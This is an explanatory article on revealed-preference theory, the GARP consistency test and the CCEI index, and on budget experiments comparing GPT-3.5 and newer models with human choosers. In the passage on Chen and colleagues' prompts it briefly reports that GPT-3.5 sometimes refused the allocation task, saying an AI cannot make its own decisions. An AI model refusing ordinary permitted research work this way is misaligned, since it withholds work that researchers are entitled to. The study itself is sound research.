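# Revealed-preference and budget-allocation experiments on language models

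## How can choices on a budget show whether someone is consistent?

Revealed-preference theory in economics infers what people prefer from what they choose. In its standard experiment, researchers give a person a budget and the prices of two goods, ask how much of each they want, and repeat the question many times at different prices. Although no single answer is right or wrong, several answers can contradict one another, and economists have looked for such contradictions in the choices of children, students, hospital patients and shopping households. Since 2023, researchers have given the same kind of budget questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

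The economist Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938. He wanted a theory of the consumer that used only prices and purchases, because an observer can record those but not satisfaction. In 1948 he wrote that the shopper, an "individual guinea-pig", reveals a pattern of preferences by buying, "if there is such a consistent pattern". Samuelson and then Hendrik Houthakker assumed an observer who knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price, as *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) recounts. In 1967 Sidney Afriat showed how to test for consistency using a finite list of purchases, which is all an observer actually has. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) made the result practical with a full proof and a fast way to run the test.

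### Two rounds that contradict each other

A *round* is one budget decision, and a *bundle* is the quantities of each good that the chooser picks in it. The bundle (20, 40) has 20 units of the first good and 40 of the second. Prices are written the same way, so at prices (1, 2) a unit of the first good costs 1 point and a unit of the second costs 2. The *budget line* is the set of bundles that cost exactly the budget.

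Suppose a chooser has a budget of 100 points in each of two rounds. At prices (1, 2) they buy (20, 40), and at prices (2, 1) they buy (40, 20). Each purchase uses up the budget and looks sensible on its own, but the two choices are inconsistent, because each bundle would have cost only 80 points in the other round.

| Bundle | Cost in round 1, prices (1, 2) | Cost in round 2, prices (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
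| (20, 40), bought in round 1 | 100 | 80 |
| (40, 20), bought in round 2 | 80 | 100 |

In round 1, the chooser could have taken (40, 20) and had 20 points left to buy more of either good. They took (20, 40), so they must prefer it to (40, 20). In round 2, they could have taken (20, 40) with 20 points left, but they took (40, 20). Someone who wants more of the goods and whose tastes stay the same cannot make both choices.

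Suppose a second chooser buys (40, 30) in round 1 and (30, 40) in round 2, again spending 100 each time. In round 1, (30, 40) would have cost 110, and in round 2, (40, 30) would have cost 110. The chooser could not afford either bundle when buying the other, so the two purchases cannot conflict. In each round, this chooser bought more of the cheaper good, while the first chooser bought more of the expensive one.

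The general rule needs a little notation. Write pₜ for the prices in round t, xₜ for the bundle bought in that round, and pₜ·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. Then xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ: the chooser could have afforded xₛ in round t and took xₜ. It is *revealed preferred* to xₛ if it is so directly or through a chain of such choices. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, is then a single condition:

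> If xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the chooser never buys y when x costs strictly less than y. The word "strictly" allows for indifference. Someone who faces the same budget line twice and picks two different points on it does not violate GARP, because they may like the two equally.

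Chains of choices matter because a set of choices can form a cycle even when no two of them contradict each other. For example, a chooser might have a budget of 100 in each of three rounds. In the first round, 10 apples cost 100, 10 bananas cost 80 and 10 cherries cost 120, and the chooser takes the apples. In the second, the bananas cost 100, the cherries 80 and the apples 120, and they take the bananas. In the third, the cherries cost 100, the apples 80 and the bananas 120, and they take the cherries. No two rounds contradict each other, but the three choices together put apples above bananas, bananas above cherries and cherries above apples. With only two goods, a cycle like this always includes a direct contradiction between two choices. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites this result, which dates from 1958, for its own two-good experiment.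 In two-good designs, checking every pair of rounds is therefore enough to tell whether a chooser is consistent.

### Afriat's theorem

Afriat's theorem shows that GARP is a complete test of consistency for budget choices. As *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) summarises it, a set of purchases is consistent with a consumer maximising a continuous and increasing utility function exactly when it has no revealed-preference cycle with a strict step in it. A utility function gives every bundle a number, higher for bundles the chooser likes better.

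In symbols, for T rounds of prices and purchases, these three statements are equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ > 0, one pair for each round, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of rounds s and t.
3. There is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function U such that, in every round t, U(xₜ) ≥ U(x) for every bundle x that costs no more than xₜ did.

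In the second statement, Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uₜ as the chooser's utility in round t and λₜ as the value to the chooser of one more point of budget. In the contradictory example, the inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −20λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. For the consistent purchases, u₁ = u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 satisfy the inequalities, because each bundle cost 10 points more than the budget in the other round. These numbers also give a utility function, which assigns each bundle (a, b) the smaller of a + 2b − 100 and 2a + b − 100. Both purchases have a utility of 0, and nothing on either budget line has a higher one.

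"Concave" in the third statement means roughly that extra units add less and less, and economists call a function with all three properties well-behaved. If any utility function explains the purchases, and some nearby bundle is always better, then a well-behaved function explains them too. No set of ordinary budget choices could therefore reveal that a person's utility function was not concave. The theorem concerns only whether the purchases are the ones that maximizing a utility function would have produced, not whether anyone actually does that calculation.

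### From pass or fail to a score

GARP is a strict test, and a person who makes one slightly inconsistent choice fails it just as someone who chooses wildly does. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, reanalyzed an experiment on 38 long-term patients in a psychiatric hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes and candy while the experimenters doubled and halved prices over seven weeks. Nine of the patients violated GARP, but for five of them, shrinking their budgets by 3% or less would have removed every violation.

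That shrinking is the idea behind the *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. Pick a fraction e between 0 and 1. Count xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ cost no more than e times what the chooser spent in round t, that is, if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ. As e falls, fewer comparisons count and contradictions drop out. The CCEI is the largest e that leaves none. (Strictly it is the upper limit of such values, since at the limit itself a tie can remain.)

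In the two-round example, the chooser spent 100 in each round on one bundle when the other cost 80. If both budgets are scaled down to 90, the other bundle still costs less than the budget in each round, so the choices still contradict each other. The contradiction disappears when the budgets reach 80, so the CCEI is 0.80.

Unlike the example, most violations are not symmetrical. Suppose the chooser still buys (20, 40) in round 1 but buys (34, 32) in round 2. The second bundle would have cost 98 in round 1, so the first comparison has a margin of only 2 points, while the second still has a margin of 20. Cutting the budgets by just over 2% removes the first comparison, and a contradiction needs both, so the CCEI is 0.98. Removing the weakest comparison in a cycle is enough to break it. The score for a whole set of rounds comes from the cycle that requires the largest cut to break, so one bad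 pair of choices can determine the score for 25 rounds.

Varian reads 1 − CCEI as the share of income the chooser "wastes". Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a more careful interpretation. If a person's CCEI is 0.9, then whatever well-behaved utility function they have, they could have done as well in at least one round with a budget about 10% smaller. For some such function, the saving is never materially larger than that in any round. The index therefore describes waste in the worst round, and the average waste may be far less. There is no natural cutoff between good and bad scores. Many researchers use 0.95, which Varian adopted "perhaps for sentimental reasons".

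Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the CCEI can equal 1 even though GARP fails, when a comparison rests on exact equality of cost. If the chooser in the example bought 33⅓ units of each good in round 2, that bundle would have cost exactly 100 in round 1, so (20, 40) is revealed preferred to it. But (20, 40) cost only 80 in round 2, so GARP fails. Any cut in the budgets, however small, removes the violation, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero when prices are drawn at random from a continuous range and each choice spends the whole budget and depends only on that round's prices and income. Ties are more of a concern when prices and answers are round numbers.

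### The computation for 25 rounds

Most experiments on language models use 25 rounds, following a common design for experiments on people. A *run* is a complete set of rounds scored as if it came from one subject. The procedure for checking a run is short, though it would be tedious to do by hand.

The test starts with a table of 25 rows and 25 columns, one for each round. The entry in row t and column s is 1 if the bundle chosen in round s would have cost no more in round t than the chooser spent in that round, and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the diagonal, which compares each bundle with itself, the table requires 600 direct comparisons.

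The next step is to add the chains. If row t has a 1 in column k, and row k has a 1 in column s, then row t also gets a 1 in column s. Checking every pair of t and s for each of the 25 possible intermediate rounds, one k at a time, finds chains of every length. This takes 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 small steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The completed table, called the *transitive closure*, contains every revealed preference in the run.

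A 1 in row t and column s marks a contradiction if xₜ cost strictly less than xₛ in round s. If there are no contradictions, the run satisfies GARP.

If the choices contain a contradiction, repeated halving can find the CCEI. The search first repeats the whole procedure with budgets scaled by e = 0.5. If no contradiction remains, the value passes and the search moves up to 0.75. Otherwise it moves down to 0.25. It then keeps testing the midpoint of the remaining range. In the two-round example, 0.5 and 0.75 pass, 0.875 and 0.8125 fail, 0.78125 passes, and the search closes in on 0.80. Ten halvings narrow the score to within 0.001.

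The CCEI is the most common index in applied work, which Polisson and Quah attribute mainly to the ease of this search. Some researchers criticize it, and several other indices measure the same failures in different ways. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe three that studies of language models use repeatedly.

| Index | What it measures | Value for (20, 40) and (40, 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Houtman-Maks index | the largest share of rounds that is free of contradictions | 1 round of 2 |
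| Money pump index | the money a trader could extract by exploiting the cycles, as a share of spending, averaged over cycles | 40 of 200 points, or 0.20 |
| Minimum cost index | the cost of the cheapest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every cycle | 20 points |

A high value means more consistent choices on the Houtman-Maks index and less consistent choices on the other two. As Varian complained, the Houtman-Maks index drops a whole round for a violation of any size, so the chooser who missed by 2 points and the one who missed by 20 get the same score. All three become very slow to compute as the number of rounds grows, though 25 rounds of two goods are manageable.

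### Could anyone have failed?

A high consistency score means little if the budgets hardly allow a low one. In the extreme case, prices stay at (1, 2) and only the budget changes, from 100 to 150 to 200 points. The budget lines never cross, so whatever the chooser buys with 150 points could not have been bought with 100. Even erratic spending therefore can't violate GARP.

The two-round example is not a much better test. Suppose a chooser with no preferences picks a point uniformly at random on each budget line. The round 1 bundle is strictly affordable in round 2 only if it has fewer than 33⅓ units of the first good, which happens one time in three. The round 2 bundle is likewise strictly affordable in round 1 one time in three. A contradiction requires both, which happens one time in nine, so this chooser passes the test 89% of the time.

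Researchers therefore simulate choosers who pick at random on the budgets they mean to use, and report how many fail the consistency test. This *random-choice benchmark* comes from Stephen Bronars, who took the idea of a consumer choosing at random from the economist Gary Becker. More rounds make it much harder to pass by luck, because choices in any two rounds can conflict if their budget lines cross, and 25 rounds contain 300 pairs. On the 25 budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9% of the simulated choosers violated GARP.

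The benchmark also gives the CCEI a floor well above zero. In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry had 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 undergraduates choose between bags of potato chips and boxes of juice on 11 budgets. The average index was 0.93 for the second graders, 0.96 for the sixth graders and 0.94 for the undergraduates. Uniformly random choices on the same budgets averaged 0.648. When the researchers instead drew each option at random as often as the participants had picked it, the average rose to 0.749. A participant who scored 0.75 in that experiment would therefore have been about as consistent as random choices drawn with those frequencies.

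Pass rates need the same correction. One measure, *predictive success*, is the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of random choosers who pass. Among the undergraduates, 65% had no violations, compared with 2% of the lifelike random choosers, so predictive success was 0.63. If every subject passed the two-round test above, it would be 1 − 8/9, or 0.11.

Because the floor depends on the budgets, scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, computed the index from the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households and got an average of 0.51, whereas two earlier studies of grocery data had found 0.97 and 0.99. Danish households are unlikely to be that much less consistent than other shoppers. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the gap to the number of observations per household, which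 was 24 or 26 monthly ones in the earlier studies and about 129 daily ones in theirs. Adding observations can add contradictions but cannot remove them. They also had to fill in 98% of the prices with random draws, because a household's records contain no price for a product it did not buy that day, and this may have created some of the contradictions.

The test also changes in the *menu format*, where the chooser picks from a list of bundles instead of naming any point on the budget line. The list may leave out bundles the chooser could afford, so cost alone no longer shows what the chooser turned down. Harbaugh and colleagues used lists of three to seven bundles with children, who had trouble with the arithmetic of a budget. They counted a bundle as rejected only if the list contained that bundle, or another with at least as much of both goods and more of one.

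### Consistent about what?

GARP puts no limit on what a chooser prefers. Someone who spends every point on the first good, whatever its price, satisfies it, as does someone who always spends half the budget on each good or always buys equal quantities. If the two goods are money for oneself and money for a stranger, keeping everything and giving everything away both result in a CCEI of 1. Andrews points out that an AI system can satisfy every axiom and still pursue a terrible objective.

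A chooser who knows the test can pass it without thinking about the goods. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried their experiment on economics graduate students and faculty, hoping to find an upper limit on rational behaviour. Most of them spent their whole budget on one good. They later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP, and that they cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about getting the snacks they wanted. The researchers instead recruited undergraduates who had not yet heard of the theory. Language models have very probably been trained on text about it.

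A low score can also have more than one explanation. Crawford and Pless suggest that the chooser may have steady preferences but choose badly, or may choose perfectly well with preferences that change from one round to the next. Both can produce the same purchases, so no calculation on the purchases can tell them apart. Experimenters who study people mostly deal with this by keeping sessions short, since tastes in goods such as potato chips seldom change within ten minutes.

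With a language model, it is less obvious who the chooser is. The model responds to a *prompt*, the text that the researcher sends it. Chen and colleagues, for example, instructed the model to act as a human decision maker and use its best judgment, explained the task, and then asked it to divide 100 points between two goods in each round. The researcher can also assign a *persona*, a role such as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model draws words from its estimated probabilities. At temperature 0, the model takes the most likely continuation each time, so its answers hardly vary. At higher settings, the same prompt can produce different bundles.

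A model may buy mostly meat when playing an athlete and mostly tomatoes when playing a retiree without being inconsistent, since two roles can have different preferences just as two people can. Andrews therefore advises keeping to one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that batch.

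## Did GPT-3.5 choose more consistently than people?

GPT-3.5-Turbo chose more consistently than people in the first budget experiment on a language model, which Chen and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. But the people also averaged close to a perfect score, and the model did much worse when the researchers worded the prices differently or offered a menu of options. The model ran ChatGPT at the time and is now several generations out of date.

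Economists often use the CCEI to measure how well people make decisions, because studies have linked it to differences in occupation, income and wealth. In a 2025 summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to GPT and asked whether it can make "high-quality decisions".

### The prompts

GPT-3.5 takes in a list of messages of three types. System messages set the model's general behaviour, user messages carry questions, and assistant messages normally hold the model's own replies. In the system message, Chen and colleagues told the model to act as a human decision maker and asked for the "solutions that you like most". They also told it to answer in every round, and said they would treat a missing answer as a random choice, to keep it from replying that an AI language model cannot make its own decisions. It sometimes refused anyway, and they left those cases out of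 the analysis.

The assistant message held the rules of the task, as though the model had written them. In the risk version, the decision maker divides 100 points between two assets and gets the return from only one of them, with a 50% chance for each. A user message then gave the prices for a round. For example, each point might return 0.80 dollars in Asset A and 0.20 dollars in Asset B, so someone who puts 90 points in A and 10 in B ends up with either 72 dollars or 2 dollars. The two goods are therefore money if A pays and money if B pays. A bundle is safe if it contains equal amounts of both and risky otherwise.

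The other three versions kept the 100 points and changed the goods.

| Domain | First good | Second good |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | dollars if Asset A pays | dollars if Asset B pays |
| Time | dollars today | a check to cash in one month |
| Social | dollars for the decision maker | dollars for an anonymous stranger, a new one each round |
| Food | kilograms of meat | kilograms of tomatoes |

To test whether GPT-3.5 understood the task, Chen and colleagues wrote three comprehension questions for each domain and asked each one 25 times. Some were arithmetic, such as what 90 points on one asset and 10 on the other would return. Others asked for an allocation and a reason. The researchers found no misunderstandings, but one of their printed examples contains a mistake. When a point bought 0.8 kilograms of meat or 0.2 kilograms of tomatoes, GPT-3.5 put 70 points on meat, partly because meat "is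 more expensive", although meat cost a quarter as much per kilogram. A mistake like this cannot lower the consistency score, which depends only on prices and quantities.

### The budgets

For each round, the researchers randomly drew two exchange rates between 0.10 and 1.00 units per point. A rate of 0.80 units per point means a price of 1.25 points per unit, so prices ranged from 1 to 10 points per unit. At least one of the two rates had to be 0.50 or higher. This ruled out very small budgets, whose lines would have crossed few others and so added little to the test.

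The researchers collected 100 runs of 25 rounds in each domain, or 10,000 decisions in all, with the temperature set to 0. They also gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample. A little over 110 of them saw this version, and the rest saw the alternative price wording or the menus.

### The scores

GPT-3.5 had a higher average CCEI than the people in every domain, and the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level.

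| Domain | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | People with no violation | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95% | 61% | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | 89% | 79% | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | 81% | 52% | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | 92% | 43% | 0.999 | 0.963 |

The percentages for people follow from the predictive success figures that Chen and colleagues report, which subtract the 0.1% of random choosers who pass.

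GPT-3.5's lead over people is large in pass rates but small in average scores. In the food domain, 92% of its runs passed GARP, compared with 43% of people, but the average scores differ by less than 0.04 because most people who failed did so narrowly. The table implies that people with at least one violation averaged about 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the domain. The few GPT-3.5 runs with violations averaged about 0.96 to 0.99, so the model made fewer contradictory choices and its contradictions were smaller.

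Random choosers do far worse than both GPT-3.5 and people, and 99.9% of them violate GARP on these budgets. Chen and colleagues also calculated how far each run or person scored above the average for random choices on the same budgets. The mean margin was 0.27 to 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.27 for people, which puts the average random score at about 0.72. People's margin was 87% of GPT-3.5's in the food domain and 97% in the time domain. The human average of 0.963 is therefore a good score on this test, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher.

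The result does not depend on the choice of index. GPT-3.5 also did better than the people on the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices in all four domains, although Chen and colleagues report those differences only as significant at the 10% level. They also collected average CCEI scores from earlier studies of people, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.918. Those studies used different budgets and sometimes records of real purchases, so they offer a looser comparison than the parallel experiment.

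### One chooser or a hundred?

It is less clear that a hundred runs of one model count as a hundred separate choosers, as a hundred people do. That depends partly on whether every run used the same prices. Chen and colleagues do not say outright, but the prices almost certainly differed. They write that their simulated choosers faced randomly generated budgets "in the same way" as the model and the people did, and they calculated a separate random-choice average for the budgets in each run. The results also point to different prices. If the prices had been the same, the model at temperature 0 would have answered the 25 questions in nearly the same way every time, so almost all of the runs would have passed or almost all would have failed. Instead, between 5 and 19 runs in each domain failed.

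The 100 runs are therefore more like one chooser taking 100 versions of the test. The significance tests show that the high scores are not explained by a lucky draw of prices. Every run in a domain used the same prompt, so the tests cannot show how the model would have done with a different one.

Another check supports this reading. The researchers built 10,000 artificial choosers, each from 25 choices picked at random from those the real subjects had made. When the choices came from people, in every domain at least 95% of the artificial choosers violated GARP, as one would expect if people want different things. When the choices came from GPT-3.5, far fewer did.

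| Domain | Real GPT-3.5 runs that failed | Mixtures of GPT-3.5 choices that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 7.9% |
| Time | 11% | 26.3% |
| Social | 19% | 26.0% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% |

In the risk and food domains, choices from different runs were almost as consistent with one another as choices from the same run. Chen and colleagues interpret the low failure rates to mean that the runs had very similar preferences. The preference parameters they estimated were also similar across runs.

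The mixtures also help answer whether the model could look back at its earlier answers. Chen and colleagues write that they sent the 25 questions "continuously, without interruption", which could mean one long message or a quick series of short ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, classify the experiment as single-turn, meaning that all the questions went into one prompt. Two of them also worked on the original experiment, so they are well placed to know, and the team kept the classification when it revised the paper.

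A language model generates each part of its reply from all the text before it. In a single prompt, that text included the prices for all 25 rounds and, by the time GPT-3.5 answered round 10, its first nine answers. It could in principle have adjusted its later choices to fit the earlier ones. If its consistency had depended mainly on such adjustments, mixtures of answers from different runs should have failed much more often than real runs. They did not in the risk and food domains. The time domain leaves more room for doubt, since mixing more than doubled the failure rate there.

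Results from later models suggest that a single prompt does not make the test easier. Wang and colleagues gave the risk and social tasks to four models, with 100 runs in each format. In the multi-turn format, they asked one question at a time and included the earlier exchanges with each new question. The two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, averaged at least 0.994 in both formats. The two small models scored much lower with a single prompt than in the multi-turn format. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.953 to 0.841 in the risk task and from 0.968 to 0.756 in the social task. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.994 to 0.889 in the social task and from 0.980 to 0.739 in the risk task, barely above the 0.72 that random choosers averaged in the original experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models have less room to reason step by step when they must give all 25 answers at once. They did not retest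 GPT-3.5, so its multi-turn score is unknown, but it reached 0.998 with a single prompt, the format in which the small models did worse.

### Did the model respond to prices?

A chooser who ignores prices can still satisfy GARP, so Chen and colleagues also tested for *downward-sloping demand*, the tendency to buy less of a good when its price rises.

They used a rank correlation, which ranks the 25 rounds by the relative price of goods A and B (p_A/p_B) and again by the relative quantity bought (x_A/x_B), then compares the two rankings. If the chooser always buys relatively less of a good when its relative price is higher, the rankings are exact opposites and the correlation is −1. A value near 0 means that quantities have no steady relation to prices. In the two-round examples above, the consistent chooser who bought (40, 30) and (30, 40) would get −1, and the one who bought (20, 40) and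 (40, 20) would get +1. The ratio x_A/x_B has no finite value when someone buys none of good B, so the researchers adjusted such choices by 0.1% of the budget.

| Domain | Mean correlation, GPT-3.5 | Mean correlation, people |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.984 | −0.826 |
| Time | −0.966 | −0.788 |
| Social | −0.951 | −0.681 |
| Food | −0.992 | −0.673 |

The correlation was negative in every GPT-3.5 run and, averaged over the four domains, for 96.1% of the people. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model responded more reasonably to price changes than the people did.

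The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because a weak correlation can reflect a preference. Someone who always wants a stranger to receive exactly as much money as they do will buy equal quantities at any prices. Their choices are consistent, even though the quantities are unrelated to relative prices. A few people with such preferences in a sample of over 110 would pull the average correlation towards 0.

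A correlation of −1 also doesn't require much attention to prices. Someone who puts 50 points on each good in every round will get exactly −1, because 50 points buy fewer units of whichever good costs more. GPT-3.5's estimated preference parameters, unlike the correlation, imply that it went further and moved points towards the cheaper good.

### Does randomness in the output matter?

At temperature 0, the high scores could simply reflect how little the model's answers vary, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment at 0.5 and 1. The average CCEI stayed about the same in all four domains, and the demand correlations did not differ significantly from those at temperature 0. However, the estimated parameter for how strongly choices respond to prices varied more from run to run at the higher temperatures.

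A small change in an answer often creates no contradiction, which makes this result less surprising. The consistent chooser in the two-round example had 10 points to spare in each comparison, so either purchase could move a few units along its budget line without causing a violation. The result does rule out that the model's preferences change completely each time it samples an answer, since its scores would then have been much closer to those of random choosers.

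Higher temperatures also produced more invalid responses, in which the model did not answer the question. Their share rose to 4.7% at temperature 0.5 and 9.8% at temperature 1. Chen and colleagues analysed only the valid answers, so the stable scores cover only the rounds in which the model made a choice. If they dropped single rounds and kept the rest of the run, the test also became slightly easier to pass, but with about a tenth of the answers missing, this effect is probably too small to explain the results.

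Wang and colleagues tested their four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and likewise found no significant effect on the CCEI in the risk or social task.

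## How strong is the comparison with human data?

The size of GPT-3.5's lead over people depends on the comparison group. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.08 above the 0.918 average of the 19 earlier studies that Chen and colleagues collected, but only 0.01 to 0.04 above the people they tested themselves.

### The human experiments

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner, using a paper form and a calculator. In one round, they had 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. Only four students had a CCEI below 1, which implies an average of about 0.998, about the same as GPT-3.5's 0.997 in its social task. But the students had only 8 or 11 rounds, and about 22% of random choosers passed the 8-round version. Many students followed a very simple pattern: 40 kept everything,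 25 gave both people equal payoffs, and 11 gave every token to whoever would get more points for it.

Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, moved the sharing task to a computer. Their 76 Berkeley undergraduates saw each budget as a graph and clicked on the point they wanted, which was quick enough for each student to complete 50 rounds. Twenty students kept everything. The researchers judged most subjects' violations minor enough to ignore.

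In *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007) used the same kind of graph to study risk. Their 93 Berkeley students and staff divided tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave the risk task to 1,182 adults in a Dutch household panel, who did 25 rounds online. The Dutch adults had an average consistency score of 0.881, compared with 0.954 at Berkeley.

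| Experiment | People | Rounds | How they answered | Stakes | Mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller, sharing | 176 economics students | 8 or 11 | numbers on paper | $0.10 a point | about 0.998 |
| Harbaugh and colleagues, snacks | 73 children, 55 undergraduates | 11 | circled a bundle on a list | the snacks from one round | 0.93 to 0.96 by age group |
| Fisman and colleagues, sharing | 76 undergraduates | 50 | clicked on a graph | $1 for 3 tokens | most nearly satisfied GARP |
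| Choi and colleagues, risk, Berkeley | 93 students and staff | 50 | clicked on a graph | $0.50 a token | 0.954 |
| Choi and colleagues, risk, Netherlands | 1,182 adults | 25 | clicked on a graph | €0.25 a point | 0.881 |
| Chen and colleagues, four domains | over 110 US adults | 25 per domain | gave numbers online | $6, and a 1-in-30 chance of a bonus | 0.963 to 0.985 |

In all the experiments with real stakes, the researchers paid out one randomly chosen round, which gave people a reason to take every round seriously. Harbaugh and colleagues also let participants revise their choices, then scored the final ones. The second graders changed two of their 11 choices on average.

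### One human sample against another

The Dutch experiment closely matches the risk task that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 and to people. Both had 25 rounds, two equally likely outcomes and nearly the same budgets. In the Dutch experiment, a participant who spent the whole budget on one account could get at most 100 points, and at least one of the two accounts gave 50 or more. The exchange rates in Chen and colleagues' task set almost identical limits.

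The Dutch adults averaged 0.881 and the Americans 0.980. This gap of 0.099 is more than five times the gap of 0.018 between the Americans and GPT-3.5.

Differences in age or education probably don't explain the gap in scores. In the Dutch data, older people scored 5.1 percentage points below younger people, the largest difference between the groups that Choi and colleagues compared. The gaps by income, education and sex were between 2.4 and 3.3 points. The way people answered may matter more. Someone asked for two numbers that add up to 100 can easily type 50 and 50 every time, which guarantees a perfect score. On a graph, the point that splits spending equally is harder to find, and in the equal-odds version of the Berkeley experiment, only one person came close to choosing it every time. Chen and colleagues also asked comprehension questions and warned people that mistakes might end their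 participation, which could have removed some of the least careful participants.

Random choices are also less likely to score high when an experiment has more rounds. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers for each of three lengths of their experiment. With 10 rounds, 37.3% scored above 0.95. With 25 rounds, 14.3% did, and with 50 rounds none did. A human average of 0.95 is therefore more impressive in the Berkeley experiment than in one with 8 or 11 rounds, and the mean of 0.918 combines experiments of very different difficulty.

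The parallel experiment avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues drew the budgets for people in the same way as for the model and kept the wording almost identical, including the sentence "My first request is 'You must provide your answers in every round.'", which they had written for GPT-3.5. However, each person made 100 decisions across all four domains in one sitting, with a median time of 30.5 minutes for the whole session, while each GPT-3.5 run covered a single domain. Boredom may also have affected people's choices but not the model's. Still, the lead of 0.01 to 0.04 is a better estimate than the lead of 0.08, which reflects the earlier experiments more than the model.

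### What the averages hide

More than half of the people had no violations in the risk, time and social domains, so their median score was 1, the same as GPT-3.5's. In the fourth domain, food, only 43% of people had no violations, so the human median was below 1. GPT-3.5 had higher average scores because the lower-scoring people lowered the human averages.

The Dutch scores vary much more. Silverman (2015), one of the researchers on that study, gave the distribution in a conference talk.

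| Position among the 1,182 Dutch adults | CCEI |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.676 |
| 25th percentile | 0.808 |
| Median | 0.930 |
| 75th percentile | 0.998 |
| 90th percentile | 1.00 |

The Dutch adults' scores in the risk task varied widely, which a single human average doesn't show. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.998, and about a quarter of the adults did at least as well. A tenth of them scored 0.676 or less, below the average of about 0.72 for random choosers on the very similar budgets used by Chen and colleagues.

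The index also has a ceiling. When 95% of a model's runs and 61% of people get the highest possible score, the scores can't be used to tell which of them would have done better on a harder test. This could make the model's lead look smaller than it is.

Choi and colleagues applied a harder test to the Dutch choices. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so the chooser should not care which account holds which amount. The researchers therefore added a mirror image of every round to the data, with the prices and quantities swapped between the accounts, and computed the CCEI for all 50 rounds together.

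Suppose someone buys (20, 40) at prices (1, 2). Adding the mirror image of this choice, (40, 20) at prices (2, 1), gives the contradictory pair from the first example, which has a CCEI of 0.80. The choice is a mistake whatever the person's attitude to risk, because at the original prices (40, 20) offered the same two payoffs at the same odds for 80 points instead of 100. The ordinary CCEI does not detect this mistake if the person makes it consistently, for example by putting everything into the first account at any price.

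Adding the mirror images lowered the Dutch average from 0.881 to 0.733. GPT-3.5's average would probably fall less, because its purchases followed relative prices more closely than people's did.

### What the significance tests compare

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with their human sample using a *t-test*, which divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

> standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

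Here s₁ and s₂ measure how much the scores vary within each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores in each group. With people, the researchers sample a hundred or so adults from a population, and the standard error estimates how far the sample's average might be from the population's.

The runs of GPT-3.5 are more like repeated tests of a single chooser than tests of many people, and the researchers could have made 10,000 of them for a little more money. In an experiment on newer models, Wang and colleagues calculated that 24 runs of the risk task and 18 of the social task would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 between two conditions, and they made 100 of each. Because runs are so cheap and vary so little, researchers can easily make enough of them for even a tiny difference to be statistically significant.

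The result holds despite this objection. In the risk task, 95 runs scored 1 and the other five averaged about 0.96, so the model's part of the standard error is only about 0.001. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. Even if the hundred runs are treated as one chooser with a fixed score of 0.998, the human average is still significantly lower. The test therefore supports the claim that this model, with this prompt, was more consistent than the average person in the sample's population, but not the same claim about language models in general.

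The comparison with earlier studies is weaker. Chen and colleagues made it with a one-sample t-test, which treats the human benchmark as an exact number, even though the averages in those studies ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Testing more models, or many different prompts, and counting each as one observation would better show how far the result extends.

### Slips, repeated questions and money

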